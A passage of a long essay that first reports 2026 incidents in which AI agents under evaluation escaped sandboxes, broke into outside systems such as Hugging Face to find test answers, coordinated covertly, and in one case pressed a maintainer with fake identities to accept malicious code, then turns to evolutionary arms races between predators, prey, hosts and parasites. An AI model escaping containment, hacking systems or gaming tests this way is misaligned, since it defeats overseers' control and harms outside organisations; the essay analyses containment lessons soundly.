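| AISI | 10 of 122 runs (8%) | GitHub and others, no total given | opened on purpose |

Only OpenAI's agents broke out of confinement. Their sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, was allowed to connect only to a software-installation service, which had internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested the sandbox, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the service. They took over parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI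 had meant the agents to work separately, but METR counted about 1,200 of them exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. In Anderson's terms, the boundary depended on a general-purpose product that nobody had shown to be correct.

OpenAI's first repairs failed much as Anderson would have expected. On 5 July, its security team opened an incident after heavy agent activity knocked the service out. The team blocked a known route to higher privileges and rebuilt the service. By 8 July, agents had found another way to the internet.

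Anthropic's agents did not have to break through a barrier, because a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that ran the test environment, had left the machines with internet access that neither company knew about. The models' instructions stated that they had none. When the models came across real companies' systems, they mostly assumed these were part of the exercise and broke in using basic methods. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, a second considered the possibility but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

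AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access so that they could download tools. In a statement, it confirmed press reports that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and it counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox that separated it from the institute's other systems. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%).

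The rates for AISI and Anthropic differ by a factor of almost 2,000, but the difference is weak evidence of which had the safer arrangements. AISI ran one very hard challenge, and a faulty prompt sometimes made it look impossible to solve by permitted means. Anthropic was searching a large archive of different tests. Neither rate measures how often a properly sealed sandbox holds. AISI's runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used.

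A later figure is a closer measure of how often a model tries to get out. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in tests that it could not solve from inside. Even a low rate produces many attempts when companies do hundreds of thousands of runs. According to Mills's sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September, though these included failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) adds that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". The figure is not a count of victims, because that phrase can cover activity much less serious than a break-in.

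Some of the failures stayed hidden for a long time. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, and the company found it in July only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted a search. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. At OpenAI, one team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, but the company began stopping the tests only after an alert on 19 July. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It later concluded that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. AISI caught the problem sooner, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

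### Skill and configuration

OpenAI's case is the more worrying one if the capability gap keeps growing. A less skilled model would probably have stayed inside the same sandbox, because getting out required finding flaws that the people who built and tested it had missed. By October, OpenAI had moved towards keeping its training and test environments offline and was using its strongest models to attack their boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found, among other things, escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. This is a sensible way for the weaker party to use the stronger one's skill, but it cannot show that a still stronger model would find nothing more.

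Some protections do not depend on the contained program's skill. If a machine has no internet connection, a program's skill at attacking networks will not create one. A correct reference monitor blocks forbidden requests however capable the program is, provided the hardware behaves as assumed. The capacity of a known channel also stays the same whichever program uses it. These protections do not cover the program's permitted answers to people, because those answers are a legitimate channel and a list of permitted requests does not show whether an answer will persuade somebody to let the program out.

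People still have to set up these protections correctly every time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic searched recent internal tests run in its own sandboxes and found that no model had broken the boundary, but that models had used several misconfigurations. It now asks outside testers to verify that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation and to monitor the runs as they happen.

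A configuration can also become wrong without anybody changing it. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The agents had no more access in July 2026 than before, but they could do much more with it.

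## From 1979: arms races between predators and prey

When both sides of a conflict can improve, a limit that holds today may fail later without anyone relaxing it. Evolutionary biologists study such conflicts as arms races, in which each side's improvement drives the other to improve. If cheetahs get faster, slow impalas die sooner and leave fewer young, so impalas get faster too, and then the slowest cheetahs go hungry. Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), asked what might put one side ahead and described four possible outcomes. One lineage may drive the other extinct, one may reach its optimum and so keep the other from reaching its own, both may settle at a point that suits them well enough, or the race may cycle without ever settling.

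### Lives, dinners and rare enemies

Dawkins and Krebs expected prey to have an advantage because a rabbit that loses a chase will have no more young, while a fox that loses one can try again. Natural selection should therefore favour speed more strongly in rabbits than in foxes, and rabbits should stay ahead. They took the idea from Aesop, whose rabbit runs for its life while the fox runs only for its dinner, and called it the life–dinner principle. They knew that a fox that keeps failing will starve, but pointed out that it may have bred by then.

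Dawkins also proposed the rare-enemy principle, which instead favours the predator. Prey usually outnumber their predators, so a rabbit may seldom meet a fox, whereas every fox has to catch prey all its life. Cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests, are an example. All of a cuckoo's ancestors fooled their hosts, but many of the hosts' ancestors never met a cuckoo. Selection has therefore had far more opportunity to improve the cuckoos' trick than the hosts' defence against it.

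In 1986, the ecologist Peter Abrams attacked the idea in a paper subtitled "the failure of the arms-race analogy". McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, summarise two of his objections: an improvement on one side need not provoke an improvement on the other, and better defences can make prey more numerous. If each attack succeeds half as often but predators meet twice as many prey, they eat as much as before and are under no new pressure to hunt better. Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, describe the reverse, in which a better predator reduces the prey population so much that the survivors rarely meet it and do not need new defences.

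### When selection is stronger on prey

For decades, nobody had put the life–dinner and rare-enemy principles into one mathematical model to see which wins. McLean and colleagues did this with two models. The first uses these quantities:

- *a* is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time.
- *p* is the chance that an attack ends in a kill, so *ap* is each predator's number of kills per unit of time.
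- Baseline mortality is the rate at which animals die from causes other than the hunt, such as disease. Each species has its own.
- *b* is the predator's sensitivity to hunger. Failed hunting adds *b*/*ap* to its death rate, so halving its kills doubles its risk of starving.

A prey animal's risk from predators is *ap* multiplied by the number of predators per prey animal. McLean and colleagues then asked by what percentage each animal's expected life would lengthen if *p* shifted slightly in its favour, and took this as the strength of selection. It is stronger on prey only if

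*b* < (*ap*)² × (predators ÷ prey) × (predator baseline mortality ÷ prey baseline mortality).

Dividing both sides by *ap* and by the predator's baseline mortality shows that selection is stronger on prey when predation accounts for a larger share of prey deaths than hunger does of predator deaths. The share of each side's mortality that chases explain matters much more than what happens in a single chase.

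Suppose each predator makes one attack per unit of time, half of all attacks succeed, both species have the same baseline mortality, and there are ten prey for each predator. The threshold is then 0.5² × 1/10 = 0.025. At that value, hunger kills predators at a rate of 0.025 ÷ 0.5 = 0.05, the same rate at which predators kill prey. With a hundred prey per predator, the threshold drops to 0.0025, and only predators that hardly ever starve fit the life–dinner principle.

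| Prey per predator | Threshold for *b* if 10% of attacks succeed | If 50% succeed | If 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0081 |

If the prey also have five times the predators' baseline mortality, every threshold in the table falls to a fifth of its value, because a prey animal that will probably soon die of something else gains little from outrunning a fox. If hunting accounts for every death on both sides, selection is equally strong on both, however long a predator can go without food.

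The life–dinner principle therefore holds for a single encounter but is an unreliable guide to the arms race. McLean and colleagues also cite research on food webs, which finds that the traits animals use to get food typically evolve much faster than the traits that protect them from predators. This is evidence against a general rule that prey stay ahead. However, their model keeps both populations at a constant size, so it leaves out the population changes on which Abrams based one of his objections. It also leaves out the disadvantages of being fast.

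### Falling too far behind

The second model follows running speed over many generations. Speeds in each species form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the faster animal wins each encounter. If the two averages differ by *d*, a small increase in either species' average speed changes the chance of a kill by an amount proportional to e^(−*d*²/4). The effect is greatest when the averages are equal and shrinks quickly as the gap between them grows.

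| Predators' lead in average speed | Chance of a kill | Effect of a small gain in speed, compared with equal sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 76% | 78% |
| 2 | 92% | 37% |
| 3 | 98% | 11% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 2% |

In the model, a side that falls far behind comes under less pressure to catch up. If predators are much faster than their prey, nearly every predator that finds a slightly faster prey animal will still catch it. The animal's lifespan then depends mostly on how long it takes a predator to find it, so its extra speed hardly affects how many young it leaves. The pressure on the leading side to improve weakens too.

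In many of the numerical results, the difference in speed between the two species eventually became constant while both kept getting faster. Which side led depended on the balance of numbers and hunger, and shorter generations did not guarantee the lead.

Prey are more likely than predators to end up hopelessly behind. When prey greatly outnumbered predators, the predators' success rate could settle near 100% but never near zero. Predators that almost never catch anything are starving, so even a small improvement is valuable to them. Prey that almost never escape can still do well as a species if attacks are rare, and there is then little selection pressure to improve their weak defence. A lagging side is much more likely to recover if each failure does it serious harm and a small improvement can still change the result.

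### How slower animals get away

Measurements from the savannah of northern Botswana show that prey can survive a large gap in athletic ability. Wilson, Hubel and colleagues (2018), in *Biomechanics of predator–prey arms race in lion, zebra, cheetah and impala*, fitted 28 wild animals with collars that recorded position and acceleration. They collected 5,562 high-speed runs, with more than 220,000 strides in total. They compared the species by the level of performance each exceeded in only 2% of the strides analysed, which avoids relying on a few outliers.

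| Predator's advantage | Cheetah over impala | Lion over zebra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 44% | 31% | 38% |
| Acceleration | 50% | 24% | 37% |
| Braking | 73% | 70% | 72% |
| Turning | 15% | 10% | about 13% |

The predators' leg-muscle fibres were also about 20% more powerful. Any cheetah that started close enough would therefore catch an impala that ran in a straight line. But the prey come closest to matching their predators in turning, and the prey animal decides when to turn.

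The radius of an animal's turn is the square of its speed divided by its sideways acceleration, so an animal going twice as fast needs four times the radius at the same sideways acceleration. An impala running at 10 metres a second with a sideways acceleration of 13 metres per second squared turns with a radius of about 8 metres. A cheetah chasing it at 15 metres a second needs about 15 metres, even if the cheetah's sideways acceleration is 15% higher.

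Wilson and colleagues simulated the last two strides of a chase, when the predator is less than a stride away. The prey can change its speed or direction in both strides, while the predator holds its course during the first and reacts only in the second. They calculated the chance of capture as the share of the prey's possible positions that the predator could also reach. Prey at top speed were easier to catch than prey at moderate speed because they could not accelerate and could reach a narrower range of positions, which made them predictable. Turning late helps the prey because a turn made many strides earlier would give the predator time to slow down and follow.

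The predator does best if it travels only slightly faster than the prey, and the collars recorded both sides running mostly at moderate speeds. But the escapes come from the simulation. The collars never captured one of these cats chasing one of these prey animals, as Science News' *Slower speed, tricky turns give prey a chance against cheetahs and lions* points out. The model is also rough. It predicted that a lone African wild dog would succeed in 8.2% of impala hunts, while real wild dogs succeed in 15.5%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the dogs catch many impala opportunistically rather than in open pursuit.

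The prey's method relies on moving first and on a skill in which the gap between predator and prey is small, so the prey would lose much of its advantage if the predator improved its turning as much as its braking. In the simulations, a predator with less than about 80% of its actual ability soon needed an unsustainable number of hunts for each kill, which suggests that cheetahs and lions are not far above the minimum ability they need to survive.

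### Newts and garter snakes

Some prey defend themselves with poison instead. Newts of the genus *Taricha*, in western North America, carry tetrodotoxin, which blocks the channels that nerves and muscles use to send electrical signals. The most poisonous newts contain enough to kill 10 to 20 people. In many places, common garter snakes can eat the newts because mutations have altered the snakes' channels so that the poison binds poorly.

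Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared the two species at 28 places from British Columbia to southern California. They used the poison levels of 383 newts and earlier tests of 2,449 snakes to estimate how fast an average snake would crawl after eating a local newt. They counted the species as matched where the snake would keep between 15% and 85% of its normal speed, because a little more poison or resistance could then make a difference. Below 15% the newt gets away, and above 85% the snake is practically unharmed.

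Ten of the 28 places were mismatched, and the snakes were ahead in all ten. At six of them, the newts had little or no poison and the snakes had only the modest resistance of their ancestors, so an arms race had probably never begun. The other four are much better evidence of a predator winning, because the newts there were moderately to highly poisonous, yet the snakes were among the most resistant known and could eat them without ill effect. At one of these, Willow Creek in California, the snakes' extreme resistance came from a change to a single amino acid.

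A newt at Willow Creek gets no extra protection from snakes by being slightly more poisonous than its neighbours, because a snake can eat either. McLean and colleagues later modelled this weakening of selection on the side that is behind. The snakes' lead also runs against the life–dinner principle, though Hanifin and colleagues suggest that poisonous prey may be a special case. A snake may die if it eats a newt that is too poisonous for it, so its life is at stake too.

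Biologists disagree about what happens after such an escape. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, read the mismatches as a possible sign that the race can reverse, with both sides giving up burdensome weapons. Hanifin and colleagues had considered this but thought the evidence was against it, because they found no mismatched places with intermediate levels of poison and resistance. Resistance certainly has drawbacks. *Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels* (2023) finds that many mutations could keep the poison out, but relatively few also leave the channel working well enough for the snake's muscles.

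It is also unclear how much the newts have evolved in response to the snakes, though the snakes have clearly adapted to the newts. In *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020) studied nine places in Washington and Oregon where poison and resistance broadly matched. Snakes were more resistant where the newts were more poisonous, as expected in an arms race. But how the newt populations were related to one another predicted their poison levels better than snake resistance or the local environment did.

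The genetics may have helped the snakes. *The Genetic Architecture of Venom Resistance* (2026) notes that this race involves one toxin and a few channels, while most contests between species involve many genes. It suggests that the relative complexity of the two sides' traits may partly decide the outcome. If one small mutation can defeat a defence, a predator's advantage can jump from nothing to overwhelming in a few generations.

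### Ten levers of power

Speed and poison are only two of the ways one organism can get the better of another. Queller and Strassmann list ten, which they call levers of power. The levers overlap, and an animal can use several at once.

| Lever | Example |
|---|---|
| Proximity or distance | Camouflage keeps a predator from closing in |
| Timing | A stingless-bee worker's egg hatches first and kills the queen's egg in the same cell |
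| Size and strength | Parents control their smaller offspring |
| Weapons | Porcupines have quills |
| Blocking and barriers | Molluscs have thick shells |
| Information | Some fireflies copy another species' mating flash to lure prey |
| Flexibility | Many plants make defensive chemicals only when they need them |
| Complexity | Some plants house ants, which drive off intruders |
| Numbers | A patrol of chimpanzees overwhelms a lone male |
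| Choice | Predators pick out old or weak prey |

A smaller, slower and weaker party can therefore still win by using a barrier or acting first. Greater numbers can also compensate for individual weakness, though how much depends on how the members fight. The list does not rank the advantages or show how much of one makes up for a lack of another, so it is more useful for finding overlooked ones than for predicting a winner.

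Queller and Strassmann also proposed a way to measure who is winning. They look at an outcome that both parties influence and ask how close it comes to what each would prefer. If the outcome is *z*, and the two parties' ideal outcomes are *z*₁ and *z*₂, the first party's power is

1 − |*z* − *z*₁| ÷ |*z*₂ − *z*₁|.

In their example, a female fruit fly would do best to mate again after 2 days, while her first mate would do best if she never did, which means waiting the remaining 18 days of her life. She actually mates again after 4 days. That is 2 days from her ideal out of a possible 16, so her power is 1 − 2/16 = 7/8. It is 14 days from his ideal, so his power is 1 − 14/16 = 1/8.

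Days may not be the right measure, though, because the first two days of delay could give the male many extra offspring while reducing the female's only slightly. Queller and Strassmann offer a second measure, based on how far each party falls short of the greatest reproductive success it could have had. A party's power is 1 minus its share of the combined shortfall. If both flies fell 5% short of their best, each would have a power of ½, even though the date of the second mating is much closer to what the female wants and measuring in days would give her more power.

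Winning individual contests also doesn't always help a species. If predators hunt their prey to extinction, each kill benefits the animal that made it, but the predators as a whole gain nothing. Power also has to evolve, so a lineage has a long-term advantage if it is more evolvable, meaning that it more readily produces and spreads useful new variants. Evolvability tends to be higher in large populations with short generations, which is why it matters so much in the conflict between pathogens and their hosts.

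### Escaping a predator and constraining it

An impala that escapes a cheetah has no control over where the cheetah goes or what it hunts next. Most of the evidence on predators and prey is about this kind of escape, so it shows that weaker animals can survive near stronger ones, but not that they can contain them.

Dangerous prey come closer to containing their predators, though they only deter them. A porcupine's quills or a wasp's sting can stop an attack that the predator is strong enough to carry out. McLean and colleagues discuss Humphreys and Ruxton's model of this deterrence, called the dicey-dinner principle. Predators may break off a hunt to avoid injury, which can explain low success rates even if prey are not ahead in the arms race.

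The imbalance of numbers, which otherwise favours predators, works against them here. A predator attacks far more often than any one prey animal has to defend itself, so it has to be careful about small risks. If every attack carried a 0.1% risk of a crippling injury, a predator making 1,000 attacks would have a 63% chance of suffering one. Prey can therefore deter a much stronger animal even if they would lose most fights with it.

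But weapons that deter a small predator can apparently do much less against a large one. In *The ontogenetic dietary shift from non-dangerous to dangerous prey in predator-eating predators* (2022), Suzuki, Ikemoto and Yokoi studied predators that eat both harmless and dangerous prey when young, but mostly dangerous prey later. They think that size and the risks of capture probably explain the change.

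Birds sometimes constrain predators more actively by mobbing, or gathering round a hawk or owl and harassing it. Queller and Strassmann cite this as a case in which even animals that do not normally live in groups gain power from numbers. Mobbing can make a predator leave, which limits where it hunts for a while, but does not confine it. It also depends on enough birds recognising the danger and joining in.

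### The birds of Guam

All these defences took a long time to evolve. The birds on the Pacific island of Guam had almost none against the brown tree snake, which arrived by accident around the end of the Second World War. According to *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*, all the brown tree snakes on Guam descend from at most ten, and possibly from one pregnant female. By the 1980s, they had spread to every land habitat on the island and reached densities of more than 50 per hectare (*Behavioral differences following ingestion of large meals and consequences for management*).

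*Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003) analysed bird surveys from 1976 to 1998 and found that the snakes had severely affected 22 of Guam's 25 resident bird species, including 17 of the 18 native ones. Bats and reptiles suffered as well. *The Role of Introduced Species in the Degradation of Island Ecosystems* (Fritts and Rodda, 1998) reports that by 1990 most of the island's forest had only three native vertebrate species left, all small lizards.

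The snake had a long history of hunting birds, though it was not unusually fast or strong. Guam's birds had no recent history with snakes and, as Queller and Strassmann explain, had lost defences that were presumably a burden to keep. Biologists call this naivety, which *Knocking on Heaven's Door* defines as a failure to recognise a predator and respond effectively because of a lack of shared evolutionary history. Rodda, Fritts and Chiszar (1997), in *The disappearance of Guam's wildlife*, warned that other snakes could cause similar crises on islands that had never had snakes.

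Guam also shows that strong selection is not enough to save the weaker side. With so many snakes around, a bird that could avoid them would have had an enormous advantage, so the rare-enemy principle does not explain the birds' failure. More likely, too few birds had useful variants for selection to act on, and the population collapsed within a few decades, before any could spread.

The remaining protection comes largely from people. APHIS's *NWRC Research Areas*, a page from the US agriculture department's animal and plant health service, lists three of the 12 native forest birds as surviving in the wild: a starling, a swiftlet and a crow close to extinction. *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* (2017) had already reported no crows on Guam, and only one small population of the starling, at an air base where people trap the snakes. The United States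 also spends several million dollars a year searching cargo leaving the island. Even so, people have caught or credibly reported brown tree snakes on other islands, in North America and as far away as Spain.

### Humans and their predators

Humans opened a gap just as quickly in the opposite direction. A person is slower than a lion and, without tools, has no weapon to match its teeth. Queller and Strassmann attribute our success against such animals to cultural evolution, in which people change their behaviour by learning from one another. Somebody who invents a better trap can teach it to a neighbour the same day, and their children can improve it. Inherited defences spread only as fast as lions breed, so lions could not evolve defences against guns, traps and poisons in the time available.

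Lions are still physically stronger than people, and for most of our shared history that strength was what mattered. They lost because people began to use tools, which lions had no way to match. While impala can only escape lions, people can decide where large predators live and have eliminated them from many places. Microbes and insect pests have been harder to defeat. They breed much faster than lions, and many have evolved resistance to antibiotics and pesticides.

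## From 1980: slow-evolving hosts against fast-evolving microbes

In ideal conditions, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* divides every 20 minutes. At that rate it would go through about 700,000 generations in the roughly 27 years between a human parent's birth and their child's, though it divides much more slowly in a real gut. Some viruses combine fast reproduction with very error-prone copying, which gives natural selection even more variants to act on. The table gives rough figures.

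| | Humans | *E. coli* | HIV in an untreated patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per generation | about 27 years | 20 minutes at best | about 2 days |
| Generations in 27 years | 1 | up to 700,000 | about 5,000 |
| Chance that a given letter of the genome mutates, per generation | about 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 5 billion | about 1 in 30,000 |
| Population | 8 billion worldwide | billions in one gut | about 10 billion new particles a day |
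| Genes | about 20,000 | about 4,000 | 9 |

In each generation, the bacterium copies its genome more accurately than people copy theirs. It evolves quickly because it has so many generations and individuals. HIV mutates so often that every possible one-letter change to its genome arises in an untreated patient every day.

The host is therefore much weaker than the microbe in evolvability but stronger in complexity. A person has more than 2,000 times as many genes as HIV, and Queller and Strassmann think that this often makes up for slow breeding. If the speed of evolution alone decided the outcome, it would be hard to explain why slow-breeding animals such as elephants and people exist.

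### Sex as a defence

The evolutionary biologist William Hamilton thought sex was part of the answer. In *Sex versus non-sex versus parasite* (1980), he proposed that short-lived, fast-evolving parasites might be a widespread enough threat to explain sex wherever it exists.

Sex needs explaining because males do not bear young. If a fraction *r* of a sexual population's offspring are daughters, a rare female that clones herself will increase her share of the population by a factor of about 1/*r* each generation. With equal numbers of sons and daughters, her share doubles. In a simulation described in *Why Sex?* (Lively, 2024), the descendants of one such female replaced a sexual population of 10,000 in about 25 generations.

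Hamilton proposed that parasites adapt to whichever type of host is most common. A successful clone becomes common, and since its members are alike, a parasite that can infect one can infect them all. Sexual parents have varied offspring, some of which the current parasites are bad at infecting. This works only if getting better at infecting one type of host makes parasites worse at infecting another.

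*Sexual reproduction as an adaptation to resist parasites* (Hamilton, Axelrod and Tanese, 1990) tested the idea in a computer model. The model started with 200 hosts, half sexual and half clonal, with a generation time of 27 years to imitate early humans. They were attacked by between 2 and 12 species of parasite with a generation time of 1.1 years. Every host caught one parasite of each species every year. The more closely a parasite's genes matched the host's defence genes, the better the parasite bred and the worse the host fared. Each year the 14 hosts in the worst condition died.

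When parasites did not affect which hosts died, sex quickly disappeared from the model. When they did, sex did better the more defence genes the hosts had, and under favourable settings it won almost every time. Sex helps because it can bring back combinations of genes that parasites have wiped out. Suppose hosts have three defence genes, each in a version 0 or 1, and parasites have eliminated every host of type 000. A clone of type 001 can produce a 000 only by mutation, which had a chance of 1 in 10,000 in half of the runs. If a sexual 001 mates with a 010 and the genes mix freely, a quarter of their offspring will be 000. By then the parasites have moved on to other types, so 000 hosts have an advantage. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledged that the model favoured sex in one respect, because a fixed number of hosts died each year and harmful versions of genes therefore seldom vanished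 altogether.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm that can fertilise itself or mate. In *Host-parasite coevolution selects for biparental sex*, Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011) kept some populations that could only self-fertilise, some that could only mate and some that could do both, and exposed the worms to a deadly bacterium. In one treatment, they used an unchanging strain. In another, they let the bacteria evolve by breeding each new batch from those that had killed worms within a day.

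Every self-fertilising population that faced evolving bacteria was extinct within 20 generations. None died out against the unchanging strain, so these worms could survive a deadly parasite as long as it did not evolve. All the populations that could mate survived. In those that could both mate and self-fertilise, the rate of mating rose from 20% to over 70% within eight generations, whether or not the bacteria were evolving. It then fell where the bacteria stayed the same and remained high where they evolved.

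Later work has narrowed the result. Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, added a few worms capable of self-fertilisation to mating populations. Self-fertilisation stayed rare only when the evolving bacteria were highly lethal, and many natural parasites are less lethal. Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013), in *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing*, used a different bacterium, which harmed males more, and found that males became rarer as a result.

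Field evidence mostly supports Hamilton. In a Kenyan snail population, flatworms had infected 52.4% of the snails whose genetic type appeared more than once, but only 19.3% of those with a unique type, according to *Evidence for persistent multilocus genotypes of Biomphalaria pfeifferi in a natural population*. Another possible explanation is that common types live longer and so have more time to become infected. Parasites are probably not the only reason for sex, but the worm experiments are strong evidence that shuffling genes can keep a host from losing to an improving parasite.

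### Evolution inside the body

Sex produces new defences only once a generation, which is too slow to help someone who is already infected, so the body's own defences have to work much faster.

Skin and mucus keep most microbes out. Those that get in meet defences that detect features many microbes share and cannot easily change. Many viruses, for example, produce double-stranded RNA when copying themselves. A protein called PKR detects it and shuts down protein production in the infected cell, so the virus cannot multiply there. Such defences act within minutes or hours. But they are much the same in everybody, so microbes have had a long time to evolve ways round them. Queller and Strassmann describe a poxvirus protein that blocks PKR, and bacteria that reduce inflammation by imitating part of one of the body's receptors.

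Vertebrates have a further defence, adaptive immunity, that can deal with microbes their ancestors never met. In the B cells, which make antibodies, it works like this:

1. Each new B cell builds the gene for its receptor from randomly chosen segments. In humans, one half of the receptor uses three segments, with about 40, 23 and 6 alternatives, and there are about 320 combinations for the other half. This gives 40 × 23 × 6 × 320, or about 1.8 million receptors. The cell also adds and removes letters at random where the segments join, which raises the number of possible receptors to at least 100 billion.
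2. The body removes many of the cells whose receptors bind to its own molecules.
3. When a microbe arrives, the few B cells that happen to bind it start to multiply. Several days into the infection, they gather with helper T cells in clusters called germinal centres.
4. There, the B cells mutate their receptor genes about once per division, roughly a million times the normal rate for each letter. They compete for fragments of the microbe and for signals from the helper T cells. Those that bind best are the most likely to divide again, and most of the others die.
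5. Some of the resulting cells release their receptors into the blood as antibodies. Others become memory cells, which can persist for years.

This is Darwinian evolution, with cells as the individuals. *Trade-offs in antibody repertoires to complex antigens* describes a few dozen rounds of mutation and selection, which can take several weeks. Thirty human generations would take about 800 years. After those rounds of mutation and selection, the average B cell binds its target several orders of magnitude more strongly. *Structure and Dynamics Guiding Design of Antibody Therapeutics and Vaccines* gives a lower figure of up to a thousandfold.

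The body makes an enormous number of different antibodies and has a good test of which ones bind, so it does not have to work out in advance what a new microbe will look like. Although each mutation is random, the overall outcome is fairly dependable. *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape* describes an experiment that started more than a hundred germinal centres from the same B-cell receptor. Selection in them was noisy but persistent, and the results were predictable.

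The weak point is the delay, because a first infection usually has a week or two to spread before the body makes large amounts of good antibody. Memory cells cut this to a few days the next time, so the antibody often appears before the person feels ill. This advantage is lost when the person dies, since children inherit the machinery for making receptors but not the receptors that worked for their parents. A mother's antibodies protect her baby only for some months.

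Bacteria are hosts too, because viruses called phages infect them, and many bacteria can pass on a memory of past infections through a defence system called CRISPR. A bacterium that survives an attack can store a short piece of the phage's DNA in its own genome, and its descendants inherit that piece. Copies of it guide an enzyme to cut any matching DNA that enters the cell. But a phage can often escape with a single mutation in the matching stretch, and the bacteria then have to store a new piece. Bacterial defences can also speed up the phages' evolution. Queller and Strassmann cite an experiment in which phages facing evolving bacteria changed twice as much genetically as phages facing bacteria that could not evolve.

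### Having to defeat every layer

Gilman, Nuismer and Jhwueng (2012), in *Coevolution in multidimensional trait space favours escape from parasites and pathogens*, asked why parasites do not dominate, given how fast they evolve. They found that hosts can match or outpace parasites when the contest involves several traits. A parasite has to get past every defence, so each extra trait gives the host another chance of escape. Gilman thought this applied to predators too, which have to find, catch and subdue their prey (quoted by NIMBioS, the research institute that funded the work).

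The treatment of HIV gives an idea of how much layers can add. Suppose that a specific one-letter mutation defeats each drug, and that it arises in about one new virus particle in 100,000. An untreated patient makes about 10 billion particles a day:

| Drugs the virus must resist at once | Particles with the right mutations |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 100,000 a day |
| 2 | about 1 a day |
| 3 | about 1 every 270 years |

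When doctors gave patients one drug at a time in the late 1980s and early 1990s, HIV generally became resistant. Since 1996, combinations of three drugs have kept the virus under control in many patients for decades. Giving the same three drugs one after another would work far less well, because the virus would need only one new mutation at a time. The calculation also assumes that no single mutation defeats two drugs. Layers of defense lose much of their value if an attacker can defeat them one at a time or if they share a weakness.

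Parasites may be part of the reason hosts have so many defences. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* studied this in Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. A parasite program could infect a host program if they shared at least one function. Hosts that evolved alongside parasites became more complex. The study suggests this happened because parasites could still attack functions that hosts had used in the past, so a host could escape only by evolving a new function, usually a more complicated one.

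### How far viruses have shaped human proteins

Hosts still need slow evolution even though they have fast immune responses. In *Viruses are a dominant driver of protein adaptation in mammals*, Enard, Cai and colleagues (2016) examined 9,861 proteins shared by 24 mammal species. They searched the virology literature and found that 1,256 of these proteins physically interact with viruses. They compared human proteins with those of chimpanzees, and used the genetic variation among living people to estimate how many of the differences had spread because they were useful.

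| | Changes in human evolution | Estimated number that were adaptive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins that interact with viruses | 1,897 | 512 | 27% |
| Other proteins | 14,370 | 1,293 | 9% |

The proteins that interact with viruses therefore account for 512 of the 1,805 adaptive changes (28%) but only 13% of the proteins. That 28% is the basis for the estimate that viruses drove close to 30% of the adaptive changes in this part of the human proteome (the full set of human proteins).

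That estimate assumes that viruses caused every adaptive change in the proteins they interact with. If 9% of the changes in those proteins would have been adaptive without viruses, the same share as in other proteins, then viruses explain about 340 adaptive changes, or 19% of the total, which is still a very large effect. But Enard and colleagues have good reasons to think their method misses a lot, because virologists keep discovering more proteins that interact with viruses, and hosts can also adapt through proteins that viruses never touch.

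About 80% of the proteins that interact with viruses have no known role in immunity. Some are ordinary parts of the cell that viruses use to get in. Several coronaviruses, for instance, attach to an enzyme on the cell surface, and some of them need a sugar at one particular site to do so. Mammals have lost that site independently 11 times and regained it only twice, probably because losing it kept ancient coronaviruses out.

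### When the virus stays ahead

HIV defeats these defences in most untreated people. Patients make antibodies that block the virus, but by the time these are plentiful, the virus has usually changed enough to avoid them. B cells then evolve new antibodies, and the virus changes again. This evolution inside the body narrows the gap in speed between host and virus, but HIV still evolves faster.

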